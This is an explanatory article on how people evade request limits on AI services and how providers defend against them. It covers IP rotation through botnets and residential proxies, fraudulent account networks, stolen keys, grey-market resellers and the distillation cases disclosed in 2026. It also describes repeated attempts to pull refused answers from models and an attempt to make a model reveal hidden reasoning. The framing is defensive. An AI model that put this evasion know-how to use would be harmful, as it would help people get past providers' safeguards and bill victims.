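# Botnets, account networks and hijacked sessions: how request limits on AI services are evaded and defended

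## Why AI services limit requests and how the limits are evaded

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run large AI models on their own computers and let customers use them over the internet. People use a model through a chat page or an app, while other programs send it requests through an application programming interface (API). The services usually limit how many requests each party they track can make, or how much computation it can use, in a given time. These caps are called request limits or rate limits. A customer who exceeds one gets an error message instead of an answer and has to wait.

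Request limits are hard to enforce mainly because a service cannot see who is making a request. It counts requests against identifiers, such as an internet address or an account name. Anyone who can present many identifiers, or somebody else's, can therefore take far more than the intended share without exceeding the cap on any one of them.

### The path of a request

When a student at home asks a chatbot a question, the request travels through the home router and the internet provider to the AI service. It arrives with an IP address, the number that tells the network where to send the reply. A household usually shares one address, while thousands of people at a university or on a mobile network may share a few. A home's address can also change from week to week. An IP address therefore identifies a connection, and only loosely a person.

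The request also carries proof that the student has signed in. To avoid asking for a password with every question, the service opens a session, a period of signed-in use during which it recognises the browser by a secret. NIST's *Session Management*, part of the US standards agency's guidelines on digital identity, calls for the service to issue that secret at sign-in. The secret is most commonly kept in a cookie, a small piece of text that the browser stores and returns with each request. A program usually sends either an API key, a long string that a customer creates once and copies into the software, or an access token, which lets an application act on a user's behalf. NIST cautions that access tokens can stay valid long after the user has left the application.

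Cookies, access tokens and API keys of this kind are bearer tokens, which work like cloakroom tickets. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard on the subject, defines a bearer token as one that anyone who has it can use in the same way as any other holder, without proving that they also hold a secret cryptographic key.

The service uses the token to look up the account, the customer record that holds the allowance, payment details and history. For a business, the account is often an organisation with many employees and keys. The big providers count usage mainly at the account level, and if the account is within its limits, the service passes the request to the model. OpenAI's *Rate limits*, a guide for developers, describes caps for each organisation and for the projects inside it, not for each user. Anthropic's *Rate limits* also describes limits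 for each organisation. Google applies its limits to the project, so a second key for the same project adds no capacity.

### What the limits are for

Providers limit use because computation is scarce and one heavy customer can slow the service for everyone else. They count tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, as well as requests, because a single request with a long document attached can take more work than hundreds of short questions. When Anthropic introduced weekly limits for subscribers in 2025, it told the technology site VentureBeat that account sharing and the reselling of access were affecting performance for everyone (*Anthropic throttles Claude rate limits, devs call foul*). It also told subscribers that some of them ran its Claude model around the clock in the background.

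Limits also contain costs when a faulty program or a thief with a stolen key sends expensive requests for hours. Anthropic caps spending at $500 a month for an organisation on its "Start" tier, and Google caps it at $10 in any rolling ten-minute window on its first paid tier. Allowances grow with a customer's record. OpenAI raises them as total purchases pass set thresholds, and Anthropic may start new organisations below its standard limits, partly to prevent fraud. An old account in good standing is therefore worth more to an attacker than a new one.

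Finally, request limits slow misuse that works only in bulk. The example providers discuss most is distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers often do this legitimately, for instance to make a small, cheap version of their own large model. Adversarial distillation is distillation without the provider's permission. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), uses the term more narrowly, for extraction that serves a foreign adversary.

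A single distillation prompt can look like any other customer's question. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a request for careful data analysis, which is unremarkable until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. If a developer wants a million answers and each account is limited to 1,000 requests a day (both figures illustrative), collecting them would take almost three years with one account but only a day with a thousand.

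Getting a refused answer through repeated attempts also depends on volume. Models decline some requests, such as those for help with weapons, but not with perfect consistency, so a person who keeps trying may eventually obtain something the model should have withheld. If each attempt had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success, again an illustrative figure, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed about 10% of the time, and at least one of a thousand about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, so the numbers show only the direction of the effect. A cap reduces the number of attempts and gives the provider time to notice them, but it does little against harm that needs only one answer.

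### Three routes past a limit

An attacker can get around any per-address request limit by sending successive requests from different internet addresses, a technique called IP rotation. The addresses may come from a botnet, a set of infected devices that one operator controls without their owners' knowledge, or from a residential proxy, a service that relays traffic through home internet connections so that it appears to come from ordinary households. The two overlap heavily. Lumen, a US network operator with a threat research team, tracks nearly 20 million distinct addresses a day across more than 30 botnets that supply proxy services. Other proxy services pay householders to use their connections, often in breach of the householders' contracts with their internet providers.

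Home IP addresses are useful for evading limits because a service that blocks them also blocks the families who use them. According to Lumen, traffic from them largely gets past lists of known bad addresses, geographic blocks and the caps that slow password guessing. The 20 million addresses serve all kinds of customers, including card fraudsters, so the figure does not measure attacks on AI services. Changing addresses does not get around a cap on the account, because all requests made with the same API key count toward one allowance, even if they come from a thousand addresses.

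An operator who wants to exceed the cap on one account needs more accounts. An account network is a set of accounts that one operator runs and presents as separate customers. Anthropic found a single proxy network managing more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once; when the company banned one, another replaced it. Some operators run accounts to serve other people. Transfer stations are grey-market resellers that relay customers' requests to an AI service through accounts they control, and much of their trade is with developers in places where the provider does not sell access. Operators can also use paid subscriptions. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from three US security agencies, describes companies that buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share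 them among teams of developers.

The remaining method is to use other people's access. In session hijacking, an attacker takes over a legitimate user's signed-in session, usually with a stolen bearer token. A stolen API key has much the same effect. This method also gets around the account cap, because each victim has a separate allowance, and around identity checks, because the victim has already passed them. The victim is billed for the usage.

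Attackers both resell stolen access and use it themselves. CNAS cites a civil action that Microsoft brought in December 2024 against a group labelled Storm-2139, which resold stolen credentials for Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud version of OpenAI's models, to people making non-consensual deepfake images. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) describes a politically motivated hacker who used stolen API keys in a campaign against several victims. Attackers who use stolen access risk detection because they share an allowance with the owner, who may notice unexplained errors or an unexpected charge.

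### How a campaign combines the routes

Attackers mix their methods mainly because providers can apply several caps at once. For example, a service might allow 100 requests an hour from each address and 100 an hour from each account. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

| What the attacker presents | Requests per hour that get through |
|---|---|
| 1 account, 1 address | 100 |
| 1 account, 50 addresses | 100 |
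| 50 accounts, 1 address | 100 |
| 50 accounts, 50 addresses | 5,000 |
| 50 stolen keys, 50 addresses | Up to 5,000, less the owners' own use |

Combining methods also helps with concealment. A provider may suspect that one operator runs fifty accounts behind a single address, but fifty accounts on fifty home connections look like separate customers. CNAS sorts a provider's clues into four groups: who is asking, where the request comes from, how the requester behaves over time and what the prompt contains. Transfer stations obscure identity with purchased credentials, origin with residential proxies and fast-changing servers, and behaviour by mixing a distillation campaign with other customers' coding and translation requests. They cannot hide the prompt, because the model has to process it to reply.

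A campaign can also spread its requests across several companies, so that no single company's limit covers the total. Many models are available both from their developer and through cloud platforms. A request to Claude through Amazon's cloud goes to Amazon, so Anthropic may see little or nothing of it. NSA, CISA and FBI describe operations that spread requests over such pathways and switch automatically when one closes. Routing services that pass queries to several providers split the traffic further. Most reasons for using these services are innocent, such as having a fallback during an outage, so a request that arrives through an intermediary is by itself weak evidence of evasion.

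### Flooding and scraping are different problems

Reports about botnets and AI often conflate different activities that share tools. In a distributed denial-of-service attack, many devices flood a service to take it offline so that nobody can get an answer. Someone evading request limits needs the service to stay up and answer, and so has good reason to keep each address and account below its cap. A flood is visible in total traffic, but a patient evasion campaign may barely change the total.

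The two are easy to confuse because request limits defend against both, and OpenAI gives flooding as its first example of abuse. The same devices can also be used for both. Lumen reports that the operators of the Kimwolf botnet broke into the device pools of other proxy networks and used them for floods. It is therefore impossible to tell from a botnet's size alone what its operator is doing with it.

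In web scraping, AI companies are the ones collecting pages in bulk, and websites try to restrict them. Lumen has seen AI companies use proxies to get around geographic restrictions and website rules while gathering text to train their models. For defenders, this means that a rise in "AI-related" proxy traffic may have nothing to do with attacks on AI services. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* pointed out that the US developers now protesting about distillation are themselves widely accused of training on other people's data without permission.

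### Why one party can pass as many

Account networks are a recent form of the Sybil attack, in which one party gains influence or resources by posing as many. The term dates from 2002, when the Microsoft researcher John Douceur examined peer-to-peer systems in *The Sybil Attack*. In these systems, computers work together without a central operator, and they may store copies of a file on several machines so that no single failure destroys it. The copies don't provide that protection if one party secretly runs all of those machines.

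Without a trusted authority, a computer can decide whether a newcomer is really a separate party only by testing it directly or by accepting the word of members it has already admitted. A direct test has to demand something that one party could not do for two identities at once, such as solving a computational puzzle within a time limit. Douceur proved that an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest member can still pass as ρ members, rounded down. For example, if an old laptop can pass the test, a machine as powerful as a thousand such laptops can pass it a thousand times. Unless all the tests happen simultaneously, the attacker can pass as any number of members by finishing one test and reusing the same hardware for the next.

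Having existing members vouch for newcomers doesn't reliably keep out fake identities either. If admission requires q endorsements, attackers who control q accepted identities can endorse as many invented ones as they like. Even a single weak attacker can get several identities admitted if honest members test newcomers at different times, because it can show a different identity to each group of q members. With 1,000 honest members and a requirement of ten endorsements, it could get 100 identities admitted. To rule out such attacks, all parties would need nearly equal resources, the whole system would have to test everyone at the same moment, and the number of endorsements required would have to exceed the number of dishonest or faulty members. Douceur judged these conditions unrealistic for any large system.

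Unlike a peer-to-peer network, an AI service is a central authority that decides who gets an account, so Douceur's proof does not make account networks inevitable. But the service can issue accounts without knowing who is requesting them. Because people sign up at different times, one operator can pass the same easy check, such as an email confirmation or a puzzle, many times. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* states that certification by a trusted authority is the only approach with the potential to eliminate the attack, and that it works only if the authority ensures that each party receives exactly one identity. Douceur offered no method for ensuring this.

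In practice, a service relies on outside authorities, such as the bodies that allocate internet addresses, for evidence that its users are distinct. Douceur warned designers to keep this reliance in mind, because a seemingly unrelated change in the outside system can undo their own system's security. Residential proxies have done this to per-address limits, because one party can now rent thousands of genuine addresses.

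Six years later, Yu et al. (2008) still found only limited progress on defences without a central authority. In *SybilGuard*, they set out to use the links of a social network to limit the influence of false identities. Similarly, an AI service does not have to prove that every account belongs to a different person, provided that each additional identity costs an attacker more than the requests it yields are worth.

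## Choosing what a limit counts

A request limit needs a unit to measure, a period to measure it over and a party to count it against. *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (Polli, Martinez and Miller, 2026), a draft internet standard for telling programs how much allowance they have left, calls these the quota unit, the time window and the quota partition. The unit and window determine how much use each allowance permits, while the partition determines how many allowances an attacker can collect.

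### Counting over time

The simplest method is a fixed window. The service counts each customer's requests, refuses any beyond the limit and resets the count to zero at the start of each minute. A customer limited to 100 requests a minute can therefore send 100 at the end of one minute and 100 more at the start of the next. Appwrite, a company that makes server software for app developers, points out that all 200 are within the rules. Customers who have reached their limit also regain access at the same moment, so their waiting programs tend to resend requests together.

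This double burst can strain a model that needs a lot of computing power, but it hardly helps someone collecting answers over a long period. A limit of 100 requests a minute allows 144,000 a day, and timing requests around the window edges adds at most 100.

A service can remove the double burst by storing the time of every request and counting those in the last sixty seconds. This sliding window is exact, but it takes a lot of memory and processing when a limit allows thousands of requests an hour. The network company Cloudflare adopted an approximation instead. Desgats illustrates it in *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains* with a limit of 50 requests a minute. Suppose a client sent 42 requests in the previous minute and has sent 18 in the first 15 seconds of this one. The last sixty seconds include three-quarters of the previous minute, so the limiter adds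 three-quarters of the 42 to the 18 and gets 49.5. One more request straight away would exceed the limit.

The estimate assumes that the client spaced the 42 requests evenly. If they all came in the last few seconds of the minute, the true count would be 60. Such errors were rare in ordinary traffic. Desgats reports that the limiter wrongly allowed or refused 0.003% of requests in a sample of 400 million from 270,000 sources.

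Anthropic uses a token bucket for its API. These tokens are permits to send a request, not the fragments of text that a model reads, so "credits" is a clearer word. Each customer has a notional bucket that holds up to a fixed number of credits. New credits arrive at a steady rate, and any that don't fit are lost. Each request removes one credit, and a request made when the bucket is empty fails or has to wait. The table shows how the number of credits changes in an example bucket that holds up to 20 and gains one every six seconds.

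| Time | What happens | Credits left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 20 requests arrive and all get through | 0 |
| 1 second | Another request arrives and fails | 0 |
| 6 seconds | One credit arrives and one request uses it | 0 |
| 6 to 126 seconds | The customer sends nothing | Rises to 20 |
| After 126 seconds | The customer still sends nothing, and new credits are lost | 20 |

If b is the capacity and r the refill rate, the number of requests that get through in any period of length t is at most

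b + r·t

Each successful request uses one credit. The bucket starts with at most b credits and gains r·t more in time t, so a customer can make at most b + r·t requests in that time. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a university textbook on computer networks, gives a formal proof. The bucket in the table holds 20 credits and gains 600 an hour, so one account can make at most 20 + 600 = 620 requests in an hour.

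According to *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, N senders with identical buckets together stay within N times the capacity and N times the refill rate of a single bucket. An operator with 5,000 such accounts can therefore make 3.1 million requests in an hour, including a burst of 100,000 if all the accounts act at once.

Over long periods the refill rate matters far more than the capacity. Halving the capacity to 10 would reduce each account's hourly total only from 620 to 610, and it would annoy people who ask several quick questions in a row. Halving the refill rate instead would reduce the total to 320. A service can also give each customer two limits, one for short peaks and one for the long-run average. Adding a limit of 2,000 requests a day would still let the account in the example make 620 in a busy hour, but would cut its daily total from 14,420 to 2,000. Few people would notice the daily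 limit, because they don't send requests all day as an automated collector can.

### Requests, tokens or money

Requests vary widely in the work they require, so a cap on requests alone gives customers a reason to pack more into each one. OpenAI recommends doing this to developers who have reached their request limit but have tokens to spare. It limits both requests and tokens, and whichever limit the customer reaches first applies. With a limit of 20 requests and 150,000 tokens a minute, for example, 20 requests of 100 tokens each reach the request limit but use only about 1.3% of the tokens.

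Counting tokens tracks the work more closely than counting requests, but the service does not know how long an answer will be until the model has written it. OpenAI counts against the limit the maximum length the customer has set for the answer or an estimate based on the length of the request, whichever is larger. Customers who set a maximum much higher than their answers need therefore use up their allowance faster. Anthropic counts output tokens as the model produces them, separately from input tokens, so a high maximum does not use up extra allowance.

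Even tokens of the same kind can take different amounts of computation to process. When a customer sends the same long document with many questions, the service can store the processed text and reuse it. Anthropic does not count this stored input against its default limits, so a customer with a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute can send 10 million if 80% of them come from storage. This makes the limit closer to a measure of computation than of text. For subscribers to its apps, Anthropic's count of usage depends on the length and complexity of the conversation, the features used, the model and the effort setting.

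Limits can count money spent, as Google's ten-minute spending limits do, so that cheap and expensive models share a common unit. Cloudflare offers websites a more general tool. The site's own server gives each request a score from 1 to 1,000,000, and a rule limits the total score in a given period. But the server sends the score with its reply, so the limiter counts a request only after the server has done the work.

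Token limits work well against distillation because the attacker wants to collect answers, which use tokens. They do less against repeated attempts to obtain a refused answer, since a short question and a short refusal use few tokens. A limit on requests still helps against these attempts.

### Whom to charge

A service can charge usage to anything it can recognise from one request to the next. The table compares the main candidates.

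| What the limit counts | What it stops | What gets around it | Legitimate users it can hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet address | Floods and password guessing from one connection | IP rotation through botnets or residential proxies | Households, campuses and mobile customers who share an address |
| Session or conversation | A single runaway or very long conversation | Opening another session | People doing long pieces of work |
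| Account | Heavy use by one customer from any number of addresses | Account networks; stolen sessions and keys | Heavy users and people who share an account |
| Organisation | One customer gaining capacity by adding users or keys | Registering several organisations; keys stolen from others | Colleagues of a heavy user, and users of an app built on the account |
| Payment method | One card paying for many accounts | Many cards, stolen cards or free accounts | Families and firms that pay for several accounts with one card |
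| Device | Many accounts on one machine | Botnets and falsified device details | People who share a computer |
| Whole service | Overload | Nothing exceeds it, but an attacker can take other customers' share | Everyone |

Address limits are hard on people who have no choice about sharing an address. A family of four behind a home router shares one allowance, which may be tolerable, but mobile networks often put far more people behind one address. IPv4, the older and still common type of internet address, allows only 4.3 billion addresses, and the regional registries had run out of unallocated ones by the early 2010s. Many internet providers responded with carrier-grade network address translation, which gives many subscribers the same public address. *One IP address, many users*, by Cloudflare researchers Giotsas and Fayed, reports that hundreds or even thousands of people may share an address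 this way, usually without knowing it. The practice is most common where addresses are scarce relative to users, including much of Africa.

Giotsas and Fayed trained a classifier to recognise these shared addresses and found that sites using Cloudflare limited them three times as often as other addresses. On average, 7% of the requests from a shared address looked automated, compared with 13.1% from other addresses. The medians were almost identical, so the difference in averages comes mainly from unshared addresses that send little but automated traffic. More automated traffic therefore does not explain the extra limits, and the researchers think the likely reason is that many people were using each shared address.

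If a service allowed each address 100 requests an hour, 60 mobile customers sharing one address would exceed the limit by asking two questions each, while an attacker with 1,000 home connections could make 100,000 requests an hour. The service can raise the limit for addresses it knows are shared, but an attacker on the same mobile network could then make more requests too. Address limits are most useful on sign-up and login pages, where visitors have not yet proved that an account is theirs.

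A limit on each session or conversation fails when a client can freely open new ones. Every new session comes with a full bucket, so the refill rate no longer matters. If each session allows 20 requests at once and a program opens one session a second, it can make 72,000 requests an hour instead of the 620 that a single bucket would allow (again, the figures are illustrative). The service has to count new sessions, or preferably all the usage inside them, against something that is harder to replace. In Managed Agents, a product that runs AI agents for developers, Anthropic allows each organisation 300 calls a minute to operations that create agents, sessions and other resources. Per-session limits are still useful for stopping one conversation from growing without end.

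The "session limit" in Anthropic's paid Claude plans covers a five-hour period of use, not a conversation or a sign-in. It applies to the whole account, and use of the website, the desktop app and the coding tool all counts towards it. Starting a new chat does not restore the allowance.

Counting usage by account or organisation stops people from evading a limit by changing address or session, but it also groups together people whom the service might prefer to tell apart. A developer's app may have thousands of users, all of whom the AI service counts as one customer. If one of them sends requests all night, the others may get errors in the morning. Only the developer can see which user is responsible, so OpenAI advises developers to set daily, weekly or monthly limits for their own users, and to block or manually review anyone who exceeds them. *Rate limits and quotas*, from Google's app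 development platform Firebase, describes a setting for limits on individual users.

Limiting usage by payment method is attractive because most honest customers have only a few, and a provider can apply one cap to all the accounts that use the same card. The cap does nothing about free accounts, which need no card, or about stolen API keys, whose use is charged to the victim's card. Counting devices is similarly attractive for apps that people use on their own phones, but it works badly for an API, where the "device" is often a rented server that handles requests for many people. The service also needs a reliable way to recognise a device, and details that the device reports about itself, such as its model and screen size, are easy to falsify. Even with reliable recognition, an attacker can spread requests across the thousands of real devices in a botnet.

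A limit on the whole service is the only kind that an attacker cannot raise by adding identities. It protects the computers but does not determine who gets to use them. OpenAI returns one error when a model is overloaded and another when a customer's traffic rises too quickly, even if that customer is within all the normal limits. It advises customers who have reached a million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. A network of small accounts could increase its total traffic much faster without any one account coming near a million tokens a minute.

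### What the providers publish

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all place API customers in tiers, and higher tiers have larger allowances. The rules change often, and the table gives them as the companies listed them during 2026.

| Provider | Who shares an allowance | How a customer moves up | Monthly spending caps, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The organisation, with further limits on its projects | Total purchases of $5, $100 and $500 | $100 (free tier), $500, $5,000, $200,000 |
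| Anthropic | The organisation, with optional lower limits on its workspaces | Usage history and account standing | $500, $1,000, $200,000 |
| Google | The project for request rates, the billing account for spending | A linked billing account; then $100 paid and 3 days since the first payment; then $1,000 paid and 30 days | $250, $2,000, $20,000 to $100,000 or more |

The rates are high compared with what a person typing would use. OpenAI's lowest paid tier allows 5,000 requests and a million tokens a minute on its larger models, and its highest allows 15,000 requests and 40 million tokens. Anthropic's standard limits for Claude Opus 5.5 range from 4,000 requests, 2 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens a minute to 13,000 requests, 10 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens.

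At these rates, the monthly spending cap often restricts bulk collection more than the per-minute limits do. At an illustrative price of one cent per request, a $500 cap would allow 50,000 requests a month, and a customer sending 5,000 a minute would use them up in ten minutes. The per-minute limits mainly protect the provider's capacity, while the monthly caps limit how much one paying account can extract.

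When models have separate limits, a customer who is willing to use several of them can send more in total than any one model's limit allows. At Anthropic, Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8 share a single limit, so switching between them gains nothing, but Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 each have their own. The monthly cap still applies to the total across all models.

To move up a tier at OpenAI, a customer buys credit that can then be spent on requests, so an operator who wanted the requests anyway loses little. Google also requires a 30-day wait, which an operator cannot shorten by paying more. If Google closes an account in the highest tier, the operator must wait a month for a new one to reach the same level, unless they have others in reserve or buy an old one.

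Google's *Billing* says that a project inherits its tier from its billing account and that the monthly spending cap covers all projects linked to that account. Because request rates apply to each project, a customer with ten projects may send requests faster than a customer with one, but both have the same spending cap. Free projects need no billing account, so there is no combined total that could be used to detect someone who creates many of them under different names.

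Paid subscriptions to chat apps follow different rules. Most Claude plans have both a five-hour limit and a weekly limit, but verified accounts on the Ultra plan have only weekly limits, according to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*. The Max and Ultra plans also have a separate weekly limit for the Fable model. Subscribers who reach a limit can continue at pay-as-you-go prices.

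### Nested limits and new accounts

A request can count towards several limits at once, and it succeeds only if it is within all of them. Customers can use this to contain damage internally. Anthropic gives the example of an organisation limited to 40,000 input tokens a minute that restricts one workspace, a subdivision with its own keys, to 30,000. A faulty program in that workspace cannot use the remaining 10,000. The organisation's total limit applies even if its workspace limits add up to more.

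Nesting limits is especially useful against stolen keys. OpenAI lets customers set hard monthly spending limits for an organisation or project, and its *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* lists an error for a single key that has reached its own limit. Suppose an organisation may spend $5,000 a month, one of its projects $500 and one key in that project $50. A thief who steals the key can spend about $50. Without the inner limits, the same theft could cost $5,000 and shut down every other program in the organisation until the next month.

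Spending can slightly exceed these caps because billing takes time to catch up. OpenAI warns that enforcement is not instantaneous. *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (Stephen and Babar, 2026), which announced Google's project caps, puts the delay at about ten minutes and says customers are responsible for the excess. The possible excess is the rate of spending multiplied by the delay, so limiting the rate also limits the excess. If Google's limit of $10 in ten minutes works promptly, a thief using an account on the first paid tier can exceed a project's cap by only about $10.

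Account networks are harder to contain in this way, because 5,000 accounts under different names have no shared parent except the service itself. The provider can create one by capping the number of accounts that can share something, such as a payment method. If each card could support at most five accounts, the operator would need 1,000 cards. The provider can also make each new account less useful by starting it with lower limits, as Anthropic does, and raising them automatically as the organisation builds a history.

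The token-bucket formula can be used to estimate the effect. Suppose a new account has a capacity of 5 credits and gains one a minute, instead of 20 credits and one every six seconds. It can make 65 requests in its first hour, so 5,000 such accounts can make 325,000, about a tenth of the earlier 3.1 million. Most people trying a chatbot would not ask 65 questions in an hour. A small company that launches a product the day it opens its account might, so it needs a way to qualify for a higher limit, such as paying a deposit or passing an identity check.

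Low starting limits also raise the operator's cost per request. If an account costs $2 to obtain and lasts ten hours before the provider closes it, the standard bucket allows up to 6,020 requests, at about 3 cents per hundred. The new-account bucket allows up to 605, at about 33 cents per hundred. These prices are illustrative and leave out the cost of usage. To make the same calculation, a provider needs to estimate the price of an account, how long it survives and how much it can do in that time.

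## Judging the scale of evasion from published cases

A provider setting per-account limits needs a rough idea of how many accounts one operator can run and how many requests each account makes. Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on both during 2026. Nearly all the figures come from cases of adversarial distillation, which the companies mostly attribute to Chinese AI developers. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so these developers would have needed a way around its rules even without request limits.

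### The disclosed cases

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of making over 16 million exchanges (a prompt and the model's answer) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. In the same disclosure, Anthropic described a proxy network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

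Anthropic next accused Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud group that develops the Qwen models. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*, Anthropic alleged in a letter to two US senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had made more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, Anthropic put the count much higher, at over 151 million exchanges between May and July. The two periods overlap by five weeks, so adding the figures would count some exchanges twice.

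At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. It drew on two main pools. The first had nearly 5,000 accounts, which used residential proxies, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. When Anthropic banned the first pool, the traffic quickly moved to the second.

Anthropic made a different kind of allegation against Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models. It found that Moonshot had silently forwarded its customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as Kimi's. Over ten days, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. It saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic attributed over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July, so the relayed requests were probably a small part of its traffic to Claude.

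Anthropic's September figures also cover DeepSeek, with over 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days in July; Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), with over 3.4 million in 17 days in June and July; and the electronics maker Xiaomi, with over 400,000 in 20 days in March and April.

The case that OpenAI disclosed on 30 September involved far fewer requests. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and providers usually hide it or show only a summary because the full text is valuable training data. OpenAI gives the customer's software an encrypted copy to send back with later requests. The operators took encrypted reasoning from one conversation and tried to get a model in another conversation to reveal it. OpenAI has since fixed the weakness they tried to exploit.

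The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 requests of this type from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. Further investigation turned up related prompts from a cluster of more than 15,000 users, and OpenAI had stopped the activity by 28 July.

These cases are a small part of the companies' enforcement. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reported that by November, OpenAI was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week over attempts to copy its models. Even 5,000 a week would be 260,000 a year. TechInformed reported that Google has disclosed a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract reasoning from its Gemini models.

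### Requests per account

Six of the cases include enough detail to work out an average rate for each account.

| Case | Period in 2026 | Requests or exchanges | Accounts | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's extraction case | 24–25 July | 16,000 | Over 4,000 | About 2 |
| Moonshot's relayed requests | Ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
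| Alibaba, spring count | 22 April–5 June | 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | About 26 |
| Zhipu's reasoning extraction | Ten days in June | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Alibaba, later peak | One day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | Up to about 860 |

Two of the rates may be too low. OpenAI counted only requests that matched the extraction pattern, and the same users may have sent many others. The Zhipu figure covers one stage of the company's work. Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in the same ten days. If they all went through the 273 accounts, each account averaged about 1,100 a day.

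A person who uses a chatbot through the working day can easily send 26 messages. If a service allowed each account 100 requests a day (an illustrative figure), and the accounts in each case shared the work evenly, the limit would have affected Zhipu, and Alibaba at its peak, but not the first four cases. A rate of 860 requests a day means one every 100 seconds, day and night, which is implausible for someone typing but ordinary for software. A coding agent may send a separate request for each step of a task, and Anthropic's standard API limits allow thousands of requests a minute. A per-account limit could therefore have caught Alibaba's peak only on accounts meant for people typing by hand, or on new accounts with low starting allowances.

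Such a limit would still have raised Alibaba's costs, because sending 3 million requests a day at 100 per account would have taken 30,000 accounts instead of about 3,500.

The rates are also hard to compare because the companies counted accounts in different ways. The figure for Alibaba's peak covers accounts in use at that time. The spring figure covers every account used over 45 days, including any that Anthropic closed after a few hours. If A accounts make N exchanges in total and each account lasts L days on average, then the daily rate of an account while it is open is

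N ÷ (A × L)

The spring campaign had about 28.8 million exchanges and 25,000 accounts. The lifetimes below are illustrative.

| Average life of an account | Accounts open at once | Exchanges per open account per day |
|---|---|---|
| 45 days | 25,000 | 26 |
| 5 days | About 2,800 | 230 |
| 1⅓ days | About 740 | 860 |

If the spring accounts lasted an average of a day and a third, they would have been used as heavily as those at the later peak. The jump from 26 to 860 could therefore come largely from the method of counting. Outsiders cannot calculate the true rate, but a provider that knows when each account opened and closed can.

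Use also varies between accounts. The 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February disclosure averaged about 670 exchanges each over the whole period. But Moonshot had only hundreds of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, so its accounts must have averaged more than 3,400 each.

The same can happen inside a single network. Suppose 900 of an operator's 1,000 accounts make 5 requests a day and the other 100 make 215. The average is 26, but the busy accounts make 83% of the requests. A limit of 100 a day per account would at first cut the daily total from 26,000 to 14,500. The operator could then move the lost requests to the quiet accounts, which have room for another 85,500. To stop that, the provider has to recognise that the accounts belong together, which requires comparing their behaviour as well as counting their requests.

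### The transfer-station market

Many of the accounts in these cases came from transfer stations, whose business is much broader than distillation. Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, studied the trade for the newsletter ChinaTalk. The customers include professors, students, hobbyists, software developers and companies that build the models into their own products. Some buy access wholesale and resell it on the shopping site Taobao. Customers point their software at the transfer station's server instead of Anthropic's and pay through WeChat or Alipay, so they don't need a foreign bank card or a tool for getting past China's internet controls.

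Transfer stations commonly charge 1 yuan for usage that costs $1 at official prices. At roughly seven yuan to the dollar, that is a discount of about 86%, and Qian gives a usual range of 70–90%. Some sources of these discounts break only the provider's terms, while others are plainly criminal.

One is capacity that the operator gets cheaply. Transfer stations register accounts in bulk to collect Anthropic's $5 free credit, buy other people's unused allowances, and exploit discounts for businesses and universities. They also divide a $200 monthly subscription among several customers. Because the subscription price is flat, heavy users get far more than $200 would buy through the API. An operator selling at a 90% discount recovers the $200 once customers have used $2,000 worth at API prices, and one selling at a 70% discount recovers it after about $670 worth. At these discounts, each free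 credit brings in between 50 cents and $1.50, so it is worth collecting only if registering an account costs less than that. Accounts opened with stolen cards cost the operator almost nothing, but Qian could not establish how common they are.

Transfer station operators may also use a cheaper model than the one the customer paid for, and the customer has no sure way to tell. Qian cites researchers at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center, who audited 17 such services and found widespread substitution. On a medical test, a model sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37%, while the real one scored almost 84% through Google's own API. Customers also pay full price for input that the provider would otherwise store and charge less for, because the stations switch between accounts frequently.

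The last source of income is the customers' data. Every prompt and answer passes through the operator's server, and records of programming work are especially useful for training because they show long tasks with solutions that a person has checked. Several Chinese developers told Qian that resale serves mainly to attract customers and that the profit comes from the records. Qian treats systematic sales of the records as unverified. *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes free services that exist mainly to collect data and whose users tacitly agree to this.

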